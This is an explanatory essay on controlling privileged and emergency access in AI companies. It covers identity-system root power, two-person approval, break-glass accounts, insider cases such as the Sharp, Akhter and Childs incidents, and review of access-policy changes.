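Saltzer and Schroeder raise a question about O'Hara, who may be able to change who can change the rules. The same question applies at each higher level of control, but the levels have to end with a power that no other rule in the system restrains, and that power remains because of three needs.

A new identity system has no accounts, so nobody can approve the first one. Whoever installs it creates an account that can create all the others. Later, people lose their login devices or the system itself breaks, so there must be a way to restore control without the system's approval, often a break-glass account. Anyone who can restore control can also give it to someone else. Other systems recognise a genuine login by trusting a key. Whoever can use that key, or replace it with another, can log in as anyone.

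A company could delete the first account and destroy the recovery credentials, but it would then be unable to correct its first serious mistake. The people who control the machines could also erase the identity system and install a new one, so the company would only have transferred the top-level power to them. I would therefore treat this power as impossible to eliminate in any system that a company must be able to repair. One person doesn't have to hold it all, and several designs try to divide it.

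#### Several identity systems

Suppose the storage for model weights requires a login from each of two identity systems that different teams run. A super-administrator of either system can't open the storage alone, but whoever set up the two-login requirement may be able to change it. Companies also like to connect their identity systems for convenience, and a server that copies accounts between them can give one team control of both. At Microsoft, one missing check was enough to join two systems that had separate keys. If the storage accepts *either* login, the second system weakens security by adding another way in.

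#### Keys held in parts

A company can also divide a key so that no single holder knows it. Suppose the key is a number k. Choose a secret number a, draw the line y = k + ax, and give each of three directors one point on it, at x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3. Any two directors can work out the line and therefore k. The first two, for instance, calculate k = 2y₁ − y₂. A director with one point learns nothing useful, because lines through that point cross the vertical axis at every possible height. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers, which makes this exact.)

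Splitting a key among the directors protects it only while it is in pieces. If they combine the pieces on a computer, that computer's administrator can copy the whole key. Joint signing methods prevent this because they never assemble the key, but they don't stop an administrator who can configure the company's other systems to trust a new key of her own.

#### Cloud organisation rules

A company that uses a cloud service often has many separate accounts, grouped into an organisation. The company can set organisation-wide rules, such as a ban on switching off logs, that even a subordinate account's administrators can't override. This can greatly reduce the number of people with unrestricted power. The rules don't apply to the root, which is the account at the top that sets them, or to the cloud provider.

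These designs are worth having because each leaves fewer people with the top power and makes it harder for any of them to use it alone. A reviewer can judge a design by finding out who can change its rules, such as who decides that two logins are required or which key to trust. If one person can still do this, that person still holds the top power, even though the design divides the work of using it.

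### A checklist for the inventory

The following steps should find most of the accounts that matter:

1. Choose the targets. Besides the super-administrator accounts, include the weights, the training data, the systems that can run a guardrail-free model, and the logs. An insider may be able to reach one of these without ever becoming a super-administrator.
2. For each target, find out what can control it directly. Take this from the system's current settings, since job titles and policy documents may be out of date.
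3. Repeat the question for everything on the resulting list until nothing new appears.
4. Add the arrows that an identity system won't show, such as pipelines, backup systems, stored passwords and the software that manages laptops.
5. For every unexpected account, remove a link in its route or protect the account as part of tier 0.
6. Ask someone to try a few of the routes, with permission, including some that the map shows as closed.
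7. Redraw the map after a reorganisation or an acquisition, and regularly in between.

The company should protect the finished map, because a thief could use it to choose which accounts to attack. Someone other than the administrators should collect at least part of the data, because an administrator with something to hide could leave an arrow off the map.

An inventory that contains only people is incomplete. Microsoft counts service accounts among the few identities that can change access controls or disable protections. SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity APM 2026* (2026) cites research by Entro Labs in which 97% of non-human identities had excessive privileges. In Amazon's cloud, more than 5.5% of non-human identities were full administrators, and in some organisations the share was as high as 18%. These are again a vendor's figures, but the problem is likely to be common because service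 accounts have no job changes or resignations to prompt a review, and no line manager to report that access is no longer needed. Every service account should have a named owner. The map should also show who can read the account's password or edit the software that uses it, because those people can control the account.

A map that leaves out vendors is another bad sign. A list of employees would not have included the contractor access that outsiders reportedly used to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The cloud provider and the supplier of the identity system belong on the map too, even if the company can't see which of their staff have this power. The map should also cover newly acquired companies. In 2021 Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's network through an engineer whose employer Microsoft had bought. The hackers had probably compromised his device before the purchase, and Microsoft then gave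 him credentials that he could use on that device.

The search should also turn up dormant accounts and machines. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) mapped administrators' access across the 3,791 systems listed in one network's directory, some of which had already been retired. If an established company's inventory contains nothing old or forgotten, it was probably compiled from the staff list. The search should cover old keys too, since Microsoft's was more than two years past its planned retirement when the hackers used it.

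## Limiting administrators in daily work

A company can't remove all privileged access. An engineer who repairs servers needs high privileges during the repair, but the company may let her keep them all year, on the same laptop she uses for email. Privileged-access management (PAM) tries to limit these privileges to the tasks that require them and the time those tasks take.

The goal is least privilege, which NIST's catalogue of safeguards defines as giving people, and the programs acting for them, only the access their assigned tasks require. This is hard to apply to administrators, because their assigned tasks include changing access. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, 2020), a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, suggests sorting access by the damage it could do. In its example, anyone in the company may read public data, but nobody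 has permanent access to highly sensitive data. Access to the underlying infrastructure counts as high risk even where the data is public. Model weights would belong in the most sensitive class, so nobody would have permanent access to them under this scheme.

### From login to departure

Suppose an engineer called Mei has to repair a storage server that holds model weights. She has two accounts, and she uses the administrator account only for work like this. CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, New Zealand government guidance, recommends this split because Mei is less likely to do something drastic by mistake and an attacker who takes over her everyday account gets less access. The split is weak if she uses both accounts on one laptop, since malicious software from an email can wait there until she logs in as an administrator. She therefore needs a hardened workstation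 for administrator work, with no email or general web browsing, that runs only approved programs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar restriction on programs for company devices and calls it a key part of the company's security strategy. Together with detection software, it blocks less sophisticated malware, and Anthropic says industry experience has shown such controls to be particularly effective against unauthorized or malicious programs.

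Mei logs in with a hardware key, a small device that uses a stored secret to answer a fresh challenge from the identity system. The secret stays in the device, so a thief who has only her password can't log in.

Some equipment can only be accessed with a shared password. A credential vault stores such passwords, opens the connection without showing the administrator the password, and changes it afterwards. Administrators can't copy the password for later use, and the company can tell who used the shared account. The drawback is that the vault keeps the company's most valuable passwords in one place.

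Mei's administrator account still has no permission to access the server. She requests a just-in-time grant, naming the server, the reason and the time she needs. The reason is most useful if a program can check it. Google attaches a bug, ticket or customer-case number to sensitive actions, as Barrett and colleagues explain. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, a program can confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. Free text is much harder to check. Mei's ticket could name the broken server, and the system could refuse a grant for any other. She could still invent the fault, so it helps if the ticket comes from a monitoring system that she doesn't run.

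Dual authorization requires a second person to approve an administrator's request. NIST's control catalogue lets each organisation choose which commands or actions need this approval. Separate entries apply the same rule to deleting logs and backups.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for two-person authorization on every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical environments, and anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business reason. The company was still implementing this design at the time. By May 2025, its two-person authorization for model weights also required a physical security key and a justification, and the permission expired automatically. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls as remaining work. OpenAI's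 AccessManager, as the company described it in June 2024, worked similarly. Either company may have changed its controls since publishing these descriptions.

In these systems the second person approves *access*. Once Mei is connected to the server, her approver doesn't see what she types, so companies often record the session. A recording can deter her and may help an investigator later, but it doesn't stop a command and may not even show it. Barrett and colleagues warn that a motivated and knowledgeable insider can trivially bypass many session-capture tools. They add that even a full transcript can be hard to audit, since some programs redraw the screen and a reviewer has to replay the transcript to understand what happened.

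Every few months, someone should compare Mei's permissions with what her job requires. Reviewers usually work from a list of roles, but a role's name can hide many of the permissions it grants. Barrett and colleagues describe a better method. The company writes down what each kind of worker should be able to do, then tries to read, delete and administer things under that worker's profile and compares the results with what it expected. Ideally, it runs these tests before a change to permissions takes effect.

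When Mei leaves, the company has to disable both accounts, end any open sessions, collect her key and her machines, and change every shared password she might know. This is much easier if most of her access has already expired.

| Step | What it prevents | What it only records | Who administers the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account and workstation | Malware from email reaching the administrator login | Which machine she used | Staff who manage devices |
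| Hardware key | Login with a stolen password alone | That somebody used her key | Identity administrators |
| Credential vault | Keeping a shared password for later | Who used the shared account | Vault administrators |
| Just-in-time grant | Use of the permission after it expires | The reason she gave | PAM engineers |
| Second approval | Acting alone, if the approver checks | Who approved | PAM engineers, and anyone who can edit the list of approvers |
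| Session recording | Nothing directly | Some or all of what she did | Security staff |
| Periodic review | Further use of permissions the reviewer removes | Permissions the reviewer accepts | Identity administrators, who supply the data |
| Removal on departure | Use of every account the company remembers | When it closed each account | Personnel staff and identity administrators |

### Replacing logins with checked commands

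Even with all these steps, Mei ends up typing commands directly into a server. Google has tried to make that rare through a project called Zero Touch Prod. Every change to production, the machines that run live services, must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency mechanism. In their conference talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) gave two kinds of outage as reasons for the project. In one, an engineer means to shut down a service in an idle cluster but mistypes the name, or pastes the command into the wrong window, and takes down a live service instead. In the other, a malicious engineer disrupts a service.

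The main tool is a proxy, a program that sits between engineers and servers. An engineer who wants to stop a job sends the command to the proxy, which logs it and checks that she belongs to the administrators' group. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits until someone from a separate group of lead administrators approves it. It then runs the command and returns the result. Google configured its servers to refuse direct connections except in emergencies.

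Having a second person approve commands through a proxy limits insiders much better than having them approve a login. The approver sees the command itself, and the log records that command rather than just the opening of a session. The proxy can also slow down actions such as restarts, so that a bad one affects only a few machines before anyone notices. But the approver still has to understand the request. Google's example policy lets an administrator run one management tool with any parameters once a lead has agreed.

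Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. That includes outages that would still have happened in a milder form. The estimate is weak evidence about theft or secret use of a model, since neither need cause an outage. I take it as evidence that direct access causes a meaningful share of accidents, which gives a company a reason to restrict that access even if it trusts all its engineers.

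Proxies take work to maintain, and if one fails, nobody can administer the servers behind it in the usual way, so Google runs several copies. A mistake in the proxy's policy can let the wrong command through. An attacker might also take over the proxy. Google argues that this should not give the attacker high privileges, because the proxy passes on the engineer's identity and runs no request under a role of its own. That holds only if the servers can verify the identity themselves. Otherwise, whoever controls the proxy could attach any engineer's name to a command.

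An AI company could probably handle restarts, software updates and routine repairs this way. Research is harder, because someone debugging a new training run may need commands that nobody has written a check for.

### The administrator who changed the logs

In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a maker of wireless equipment, used his administrative access to download gigabytes of the company's confidential data while interviewing for another job. Court documents don't name the company, but SecurityWeek identifies it as Ubiquiti. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, Sharp concealed his actions by altering the log retention policies, which determine how long a company keeps its records, and changing the names of session files so that coworkers would appear responsible.

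The company then put him on the team repairing the damage. While on that team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded about $1.9 million. The company refused, and he published some of the stolen files. He pleaded guilty in February 2023 and received a six-year sentence that May.

A hardware key or a separate account would have done little to stop Sharp, because the company had authorized his access. Requiring approval for large downloads might have helped. His power over the logs was the more serious problem, since he could both take the data and decide how long the evidence lasted. Requiring two people to approve the deletion of logs is not enough if one person can shorten the retention period and wait for the software to delete them. Changing the retention period needs the same approval, and ideally the logs are stored where the administrator can't alter them.

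He seems to have been caught partly by luck. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, which summarised the allegations in 2021, says he was hiding his internet address until a brief outage at his home exposed it during the theft. The case also shows why a company needs at least one investigator who never had administrator access to the affected system, since the people who know a system well enough to repair it are often those who could have attacked it.

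### The account that outlived a dismissal

The twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor that supplied software and hosted data for US federal agencies. Sims identifies the contractor as Opexus in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. Both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. When the company discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired them both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

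According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection at about 4:50 p.m., around the moment it fired him and Muneeb. Sohaib tried to log in five minutes later and failed. Muneeb's access still worked, and he allegedly began deleting databases at about 4:56 and had removed roughly 96 by 5:52. That evening he allegedly copied about 1,805 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) files from his company laptop to a USB drive.

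A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* puts the duration of the deletions at "several hours", longer than the indictment does. Sims reports that Muneeb signed a plea deal and later tried to withdraw it.

The company evidently could cut off access at the right moment, because it did so for one brother. An average removal time could hide a failure like this, since one prompt removal offsets one late one. A better measure is the time between a person learning of their dismissal and their *last* account or session being cut off, and the company should look at the worst case.

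Just-in-time access would have given the company a second safeguard. If Muneeb had needed a new grant to delete a database, he could still have entered the network through his forgotten account, but he could have done much less there. Requiring another person, other than his brother, to approve each deletion would have limited the damage further.

### When a second approver adds nothing

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many routine requests that they stop reading them. If 40 engineers each make six requests a day and a careful check takes three minutes, checking all 240 requests takes 12 hours a day. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an approver who accepts everything is right 99.99% of the time and may go years without learning that anything is wrong. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits turn into rubber stamps where the culture doesn't support them. Approvals are at least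 as vulnerable, because a colleague is waiting for the answer.

Even an attentive approver may not be an effective check. An approver who doesn't understand storage systems can't tell whether Mei's command is normal, and one who reports to her may not feel able to refuse. If she can choose among 30 approvers, she can ask the one most likely to agree.

A company can partly measure whether approvers read what they approve. The simplest measure is the time between opening a request and approving it, which leaves out any time the request spent in a queue. If people typically approve a page of commands in eight seconds, they aren't reading it. A longer time proves less, because approvers who know about the measure can leave the request open before they click.

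The refusal rate is harder to interpret, because an approver who has refused none of 1,000 requests may be careless or may have careful colleagues. It helps to count the requests that approvers sent back for a narrower scope or a better reason, and to compare approvers who handle similar work. If four of them return one request in 30 and the fifth returns none, the company should talk to the fifth.

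Seeded test requests come closest to measuring whether approvers refuse bad requests. Someone outside the approving team files requests that a careful person should refuse, such as one with a genuine ticket number but the wrong server. The system must ensure that approving a test request grants no access. If p is the chance that an approver lets a bad request through, the chance of refusing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest p still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, which is about 14% for 20 tests and 5% for 60. A few tests can therefore expose a very bad approver but can't establish that someone is very good. The tests also cover only the kinds of bad request that the testers thought of.

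Still, I think the tests are worth running even in small numbers, because they give approvers a reason to read the requests. Asking for fewer approvals is more important. If software can safely decide 230 of the 240 daily requests, approvers can review the other ten in half an hour and focus on weights, logs and changes to access.

### Where PAM stops

Mei can't approve her own request, but a PAM engineer may be able to add himself to the list of approvers, lengthen a grant or exempt an account from recording. In a small company, two or three people may do every job in the table's last column. Putting PAM's administrators under PAM helps only if they can't change the settings that apply to them, so the company has to control changes to those settings separately.

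PAM also does little to prevent harm that fits within an approved task. Before the dismissals, Sohaib Akhter looked up the password of someone who had complained to the EEOC, apparently using access that came with his job. He gave the password to his brother, and it was then used to get into the complainant's email. In an AI company, an engineer with a valid two-hour grant to test a guardrail-free model could spend part of that time using it for her own purposes. The reason on her request would be true, so a reviewer would have to examine her prompts to discover the misuse.

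Two people who agree to cheat can satisfy a two-person rule. Anthropic claimed only that its second approval makes a compromise of any *one* account less likely to expose the weights. Seeded tests won't find a dishonest approver, because he can refuse every suspicious request except his accomplice's. Assigning approvers at random makes this collusion harder, as long as neither person can change how the system assigns them.

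## Setting up and supervising emergency accounts

Mei's just-in-time grant depends on an approval service, and her login depends on the identity system. If either fails, she may be unable to reach the machine she needs to repair. Companies therefore keep break-glass accounts, which are emergency accounts that work without the services that normally check an administrator. An account that depends on fewer of those services is more likely to work in an outage, but there are also fewer checks on anyone who uses it when there is no outage.

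Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies' websites, protects its infrastructure with the security products it sells, so an outage across its network could also cut off the tools its engineers needed to fix it. Only a handful of people could use its emergency routes, and those routes gave them limited tools. After global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025, the company built backup authorization routes for 18 key services. On 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 staff.

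Cloudflare wanted emergency tools to be more widely available because it mainly worried about a long outage. An AI company that also worries about misuse by its own staff could divide the tools, giving many engineers emergency access to find faults and reverse bad updates but letting very few people change who has access.

### The network only one engineer could administer

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in the department that ran San Francisco's city network, FiberWAN. According to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), he alone had administrative access from the spring of 2007. His manager, Herbert Tong, learned of this in May and recognised the danger. Tong didn't confront Childs because he feared Childs would do less work, and he hoped to move him to another project once the network was finished.

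Tong thought he had other ways to get in. Before a long absence, Childs gave him a sealed envelope that Childs said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove he hadn't used them, so he never learned whether they worked. Tong also expected to be able to use the devices' password-recovery feature, but Childs disabled it on the devices at city departments. Childs couldn't disable it on the core devices, so he stored their configurations only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Password recovery required a restart, which would have erased the configurations the network ran on.

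Childs had his own emergency route. After a fire cut power to two sites in March 2008, he installed equipment there that let him restore the core devices remotely, even from home. The network kept no record when he used it.

On 9 July 2008, managers told Childs they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He claimed he no longer had access, then gave them incorrect passwords. On 21 July he gave the correct ones to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, through his attorney. The network kept running, but for 12 days the city could not diagnose faults, change settings or remove Childs as administrator. It also postponed planned work on the building's power supply, because a power cut could have erased the configurations. A jury convicted him of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorized user. He received a four-year prison sentence and had to pay $1,485,791 in restitution. Courthouse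 News reports that he conceded he might owe $380,000 for the lockout but disputed the $1.1 million the city spent on security afterwards. The court rejected his argument.

Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. His concern was reasonable at the handover, because the managers asked for the passwords with a speakerphone on, which three experts testified was unwise. A defence expert added that managers generally don't need administrative access. But a second engineer could have held that access, and Childs refused to give it to his own assistant. A company needs a second means of administrative access that the main administrator can't disable, and someone other than that administrator has to test it.

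### Microsoft's current guidance

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts for Entra ID, so that losing one doesn't lock the company out. They should be cloud-only, which means they exist only in Entra ID and don't depend on the company's own servers to check the login. Otherwise, a fault in those servers could disable the emergency accounts along with everyone else's.

Each emergency account permanently holds the Global Administrator role, the kind of standing access that privileged access management (PAM) otherwise tries to remove. This prevents a lockout that Microsoft describes, in which every top-level administrator needs approval to activate the role but all the approvers have left the company. Nobody can then activate the role, which is also needed to appoint a new approver.

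Entra ID also has login policies, called Conditional Access, which can, for example, require an approved device. Microsoft advises excluding emergency accounts from every policy that could block them, and suggests putting them in a dedicated group for this purpose. Anyone who can add members to that group can exempt other accounts from the same policies, so the company should protect the group as part of the control plane.

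Older advice was to exempt at least one emergency account from multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one kind of proof of identity. The account relied instead on a long random password, which companies often wrote down in parts and kept in separate safes. The exemption made sense when the second proof usually came through a phone, because the phone network might be down during an emergency. But multi-factor authentication is now mandatory for administrators, including those using emergency accounts, so a password alone may not get them in.

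For emergency accounts, Microsoft now recommends a passkey, such as a hardware key, or a certificate if the company already has a system for issuing certificates. Both resist phishing because the user has no password to type into a fake login page. A hardware key also works without a phone network, which removes most of the reason for the old exemption. These accounts should use a different login method from the one ordinary administrators use, so that one fault doesn't disable both. Emergency credentials must not expire, which makes certificates less convenient because they normally expire.

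Every login to an emergency account should trigger an alert. In Microsoft's example, a program searches the login records at regular intervals and emails or texts other administrators if it finds one. If the search runs every five minutes, an intruder could go unnoticed for up to five minutes, plus any delay in delivering the records. A Global Administrator may also be able to turn off the alert, so the company should keep a copy of the records where the account can't reach it, as with the logs in the Sharp case.

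Staff should test each account at least every 90 days, and after relevant staff changes, by logging in, completing an administrative task and confirming that the alert works. They should also check that nobody has registered a personal device for the account, because whoever sets up the account could register a second key and keep it.

Microsoft advises telling monitoring staff about each drill in advance. This prevents false alarms, but it also gives an insider a chance to misuse the account while staff are expecting a login. An announced drill also doesn't test whether staff would respond to an unexpected alert. For some drills, the company could instead tell only one person, who is not on the monitoring team.

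Microsoft's guidance deals mainly with accidental lockouts. It calls for several members of the administration team to have access to the stored credentials but doesn't require two of them to act together, so a company that worries about insiders has to add that requirement itself.

### Other ways to hold emergency access

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues against permanent emergency privileges because they often contribute to the incidents they are supposed to fix. It proposes emergency accounts that have no permissions and can only request temporary access, which several people must approve. A thief could do very little with one of these accounts. But staff couldn't use them to repair a broken approval service, because the accounts need that service to get access. A company could use request-only accounts whenever approvals still work, and keep accounts with permanent privileges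 for when they don't. The accounts with permanent privileges would then have so little legitimate use that any login would stand out.

A service account can log in without a person present and can provide another way in if the part of the system that handles human logins fails. However, an insider who copies the account's secret can often use it from another machine without anyone noticing. The log then shows the program's name, which may not reveal who used the account. These are serious drawbacks for a company trying to restrain its own administrators.

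Keeping a hardware key in a sealed, numbered bag makes theft easier to notice if someone other than the key's holder inspects the bag. The seal doesn't prevent anyone from using the key.

Splitting a credential helps prevent misuse. A company can divide a numerical key mathematically, as in the example of the three directors, but the secret in a hardware key can't be taken out and divided. The hardware key usually needs a PIN, though, so the company can lock the key in one safe and the PIN in another, with different people able to open each. Neither group can then log in without the other, as long as nobody in the first group learned the PIN during setup. More than one person must be able to open each safe in case someone is unreachable, but each additional person is another potential colluder.

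### A worked emergency procedure

Suppose the identity system stops accepting administrators' logins at two in the morning. The company has split the emergency credential between two safes, and the people who open them report to different managers. The times and limits below are illustrative, and a company should set its own after timing several drills.

| Illustrative time | What happens |
|---|---|
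| 02:00 | The on-call engineer can't log in with her administrator account. |
| 02:10 | An engineer from another team tries his own administrator account on a different machine and also fails. The incident lead declares an emergency and writes down what has failed and which settings need to change. |
| 02:15 | The lead phones a duty contact outside the administrators' reporting line, such as a person appointed by the board's audit committee. |
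| 02:45 | One holder opens the safe containing the key, and another opens the safe containing the PIN. Each safe sends an alert to the duty contact without using the company's network. |
| 02:55 | The holders log in at a secure workstation reserved for this purpose, which triggers another alert to the duty contact. One makes the changes while the other watches and keeps a written record. |
| 04:55, two hours after login | The session must end. Continuing requires a new declaration from a different lead and another call to the duty contact. |
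| Within 12 hours of the session ending | Staff who did not take part replace the key and PIN, test the new ones and change the safe combinations. |
| Within 2 days | Someone who did not take part compares all accounts, groups and policies with a copy made before the emergency. |
| Within 10 days | Reviewers outside the administrators' reporting line finish their report and send it to the board. |

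The two-hour limit is the hardest part to enforce, because a Global Administrator can change most of the rules that might end her session. The duty contact has to treat any use after the deadline as an attack and arrange in advance who can block the account. Even in a session that ends on time, an insider could take a minute or two to create a second administrator account and save it for later. Comparing the settings with the earlier copy should reveal that account, provided the emergency account could not alter the copy.

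Emergency access to data can be much narrower. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a signed token for opening health records in an emergency. The token specifies what the user may see and when the permission ends, and a separate controller enforces both limits. An AI company could use a similar token to give an engineer access to one damaged training file. The token only works if the controller is working, so the company would still need a break-glass account to repair the controller.

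### When emergency access becomes routine

Hospitals let staff override normal permissions because a doctor may urgently need the records of a patient she has never treated. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital's access logs and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Auditing them was difficult because the log was very large and the reasons staff entered were mostly uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports that in a Norwegian study, possibly the same one, staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and around 45% of users had done so.

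People have to override normal permissions to do their jobs when those permissions don't match the way they work, so these figures don't mean that nearly half the users were snooping. But routine overrides make snooping harder to find, because a nurse who looks up a neighbour leaves the same kind of log entry as a colleague treating a patient.

Later studies tried to reduce the number of entries people have to check. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) noted that the University of Michigan Health System had collected over 4 million access records in one week. They proposed using software to look for a reason for each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor, so that reviewers could concentrate on accesses without one. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that such explanations accounted for over 94% of accesses.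 At Michigan's volume, that could still leave as many as 240,000 accesses a week to review. An explained access can also be improper, since a doctor with an appointment may read more than she needs.

Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018), in *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones. They checked the results by hand and with outside experts. The hospital's data protection officer could then examine the questionable cases instead of a random sample. Van Andel, Beerepoot and colleagues (2021), in *DEUCE*, used a similar approach at a Dutch hospital, which adopted it. They reasoned that clearly authorized access is easier to identify than access that is not.

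An AI company can apply the same idea by matching each emergency login to a fault recorded by a monitoring system that the user doesn't control. It should also have far fewer emergencies than a hospital, so it can set low warning thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that it expects one genuine lockout a year, or 0.25 a quarter. If lockouts happen independently, the chance of two or more in a quarter is 1 − e^(−0.25)(1 + 0.25), or about 2.6%. Two emergency logins in a quarter, not counting drills, would therefore be unusual enough to investigate, though the company shouldn't assume that anyone has done wrong. The true chance is probably higher than 2.6%, because outages tend to cluster when a failed repair causes another one.

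Lesser overrides, such as skipping a second approval during an urgent repair, will be more common. For these, the company can base its threshold on how many it can properly review. If, again for illustration, a review takes four hours and reviewers have 16 hours a month, they can handle four overrides a month. A fifth would force them to review less thoroughly, so the company should then reduce the number of overrides or add reviewers. If people give the same reason twice, it should also consider changing the ordinary process so that they no longer need an override.

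### False emergencies

An administrator who can cause an outage can choose when the emergency happens. She might break the identity system on a night when a friend is one of the holders on duty. The second engineer's test wouldn't expose her, because the outage would be real. The reviewers must therefore investigate what caused the failure as well as how people responded. Nobody who runs the identity system should be able to open either safe.

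A leader might get the safes opened without breaking anything. She could claim that a rival is about to steal the weights, or that a government needs an answer tonight, and insist that there is no time for normal approvals. Sometimes she would be right, and the holders would have little chance of checking in the middle of the night. Opening the safes should therefore depend on a condition that engineers can test, however serious the leader says the situation is. Microsoft's guidance for reviewing each use defines an actual emergency as a situation in which no administrator could use a regular account. Under that test, the safes would stay closed as long as any administrator could still use one.

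This rule doesn't cover every emergency. Logins might be working normally while an intruder uses a stolen administrator account, and waiting for approval could give the intruder time to do more damage. The company could have a separate emergency account that can only suspend other accounts and halt running jobs. One person could use it immediately, because it can't grant access.

A leader could also take advantage of a real outage. Suppose the holders have logged in to repair the identity system, and the chief executive tells them to give her account access to the weights. They have a simple reason to refuse, because the written declaration doesn't list that change. They should also be able to call the duty contact, and they need the same protection as any engineer who refuses an order. If they obey, the comparison of settings two days later would probably come too late. The storage that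 holds the weights therefore needs its own alert for new permissions, sent directly to the duty contact.

She could avoid this confrontation by appointing more compliant holders before the outage. The company therefore has to protect the list of holders as carefully as it protects the safes.

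## Controlling changes to the access rules themselves

The list of people who can access protected systems is a setting that somebody can edit, and so is the number of approvals a request needs. A two-person rule is therefore no stronger than the controls on changing it. If reading the model weights takes two approvals, but one engineer can set that number to zero by herself, she can then read the weights without anyone's approval.

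The power to change a rule has four levels:

1. The protected action, such as reading the weights.
2. The policy that governs the action, which sets who must approve it.
3. The process for changing the policy, such as a review of every edit by another engineer.
4. The people who can switch that process off, often the administrators of the service where the company keeps its code.

The protection is only as strong as its weakest level. If the action and the policy change each need two people, but one administrator can disable the review, that administrator can bypass both requirements alone. Adding a third approver for the action won't prevent this.

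Companies can easily overlook the administrators at the top level. Many companies keep their code on GitHub, which can require a review before a change enters the main version. GitHub's *Bypass branch protections with a new permission* (2022) explains that the older form of these protections binds every administrator only if the company ticks a separate box. The newer form is the ruleset, and according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*, anyone who can edit a ruleset can temporarily disable it or change who may bypass it. The administrators of a single repository can't edit a ruleset set by the whole organisation, which leaves this power with fewer people at a higher level.

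Companies also need to enforce their review processes. In February 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, changed the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, Fortune (2025) reported. In May another employee's change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or video games. xAI said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). These are the company's own explanations, and they concern a chatbot's instructions rather than access rules, but access rules have the same weakness if the system accepts unreviewed changes.

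### Keeping policy as reviewed code

A company can keep its access policy in a file and review every change to it like a change to code. An engineer proposes an edit, and someone else compares the old and new versions before approving it. SLSA's *Source*, part of an open specification for protecting software from tampering, requires two trusted people to agree to each change. Their approval must cover the final version, so the author can't add a line afterwards. If the code is changed while a control is switched off, the company can't claim unbroken protection and has to start its record again. An administrator who disables review for ten minutes to make a change therefore leaves a gap that an auditor can find.

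Automatic tests then check the new policy, for example by confirming that an engineer with only one approval still can't read the weights. The company can also run the policy in a trial mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, report that Google started with trial mode but found that its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically uses trial mode only briefly before enforcing the rules.

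Next, a build system signs the approved policy, and the machines that enforce it accept only signed versions. Whoever controls the signing key can skip every earlier step, so the people who write the policy shouldn't have it. For a similar system that checks software before it runs, Lees and Chuvakin advise keeping the policy, the authorities trusted to sign and the signed statements in three separate projects. This divides control only if different people administer the projects.

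Finally, a program regularly compares the running rules with those in the approved file, because an administrator with direct access may have changed the live system without editing the file. The program should send its alerts to someone who can't make such a change.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google applies these steps to the software that runs on Borg, its system for scheduling jobs across machines. Google (2019) first presented the design, called Binary Authorization for Borg, as protection against employees who misuse their access and outsiders who steal an employee's credentials. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the system as of May 2024.

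Each service on Borg runs under its own identity, which determines what data it can reach. The service's owners write a policy specifying which code and configuration may run under that identity, and any change to the policy needs a code review. When an engineer submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. The controller issues the certificate that the job needs to prove its identity to other services only if the job passes this check.

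By default, the code must come from a specified place in Google's repository, which generally means someone has reviewed it. An isolated build system must have built it and signed a record of its sources. The configuration goes through review too. These checks apply even to an engineer authorized to deploy the service, so she can't quietly add a line that copies its data.

At least once a day, another process compares running jobs with the current policies and notifies the service's owners if a job doesn't comply. This works well for mistakes, but if the owners are the insiders, the notice goes to the wrong people. An AI company should therefore also send it to someone outside the team.

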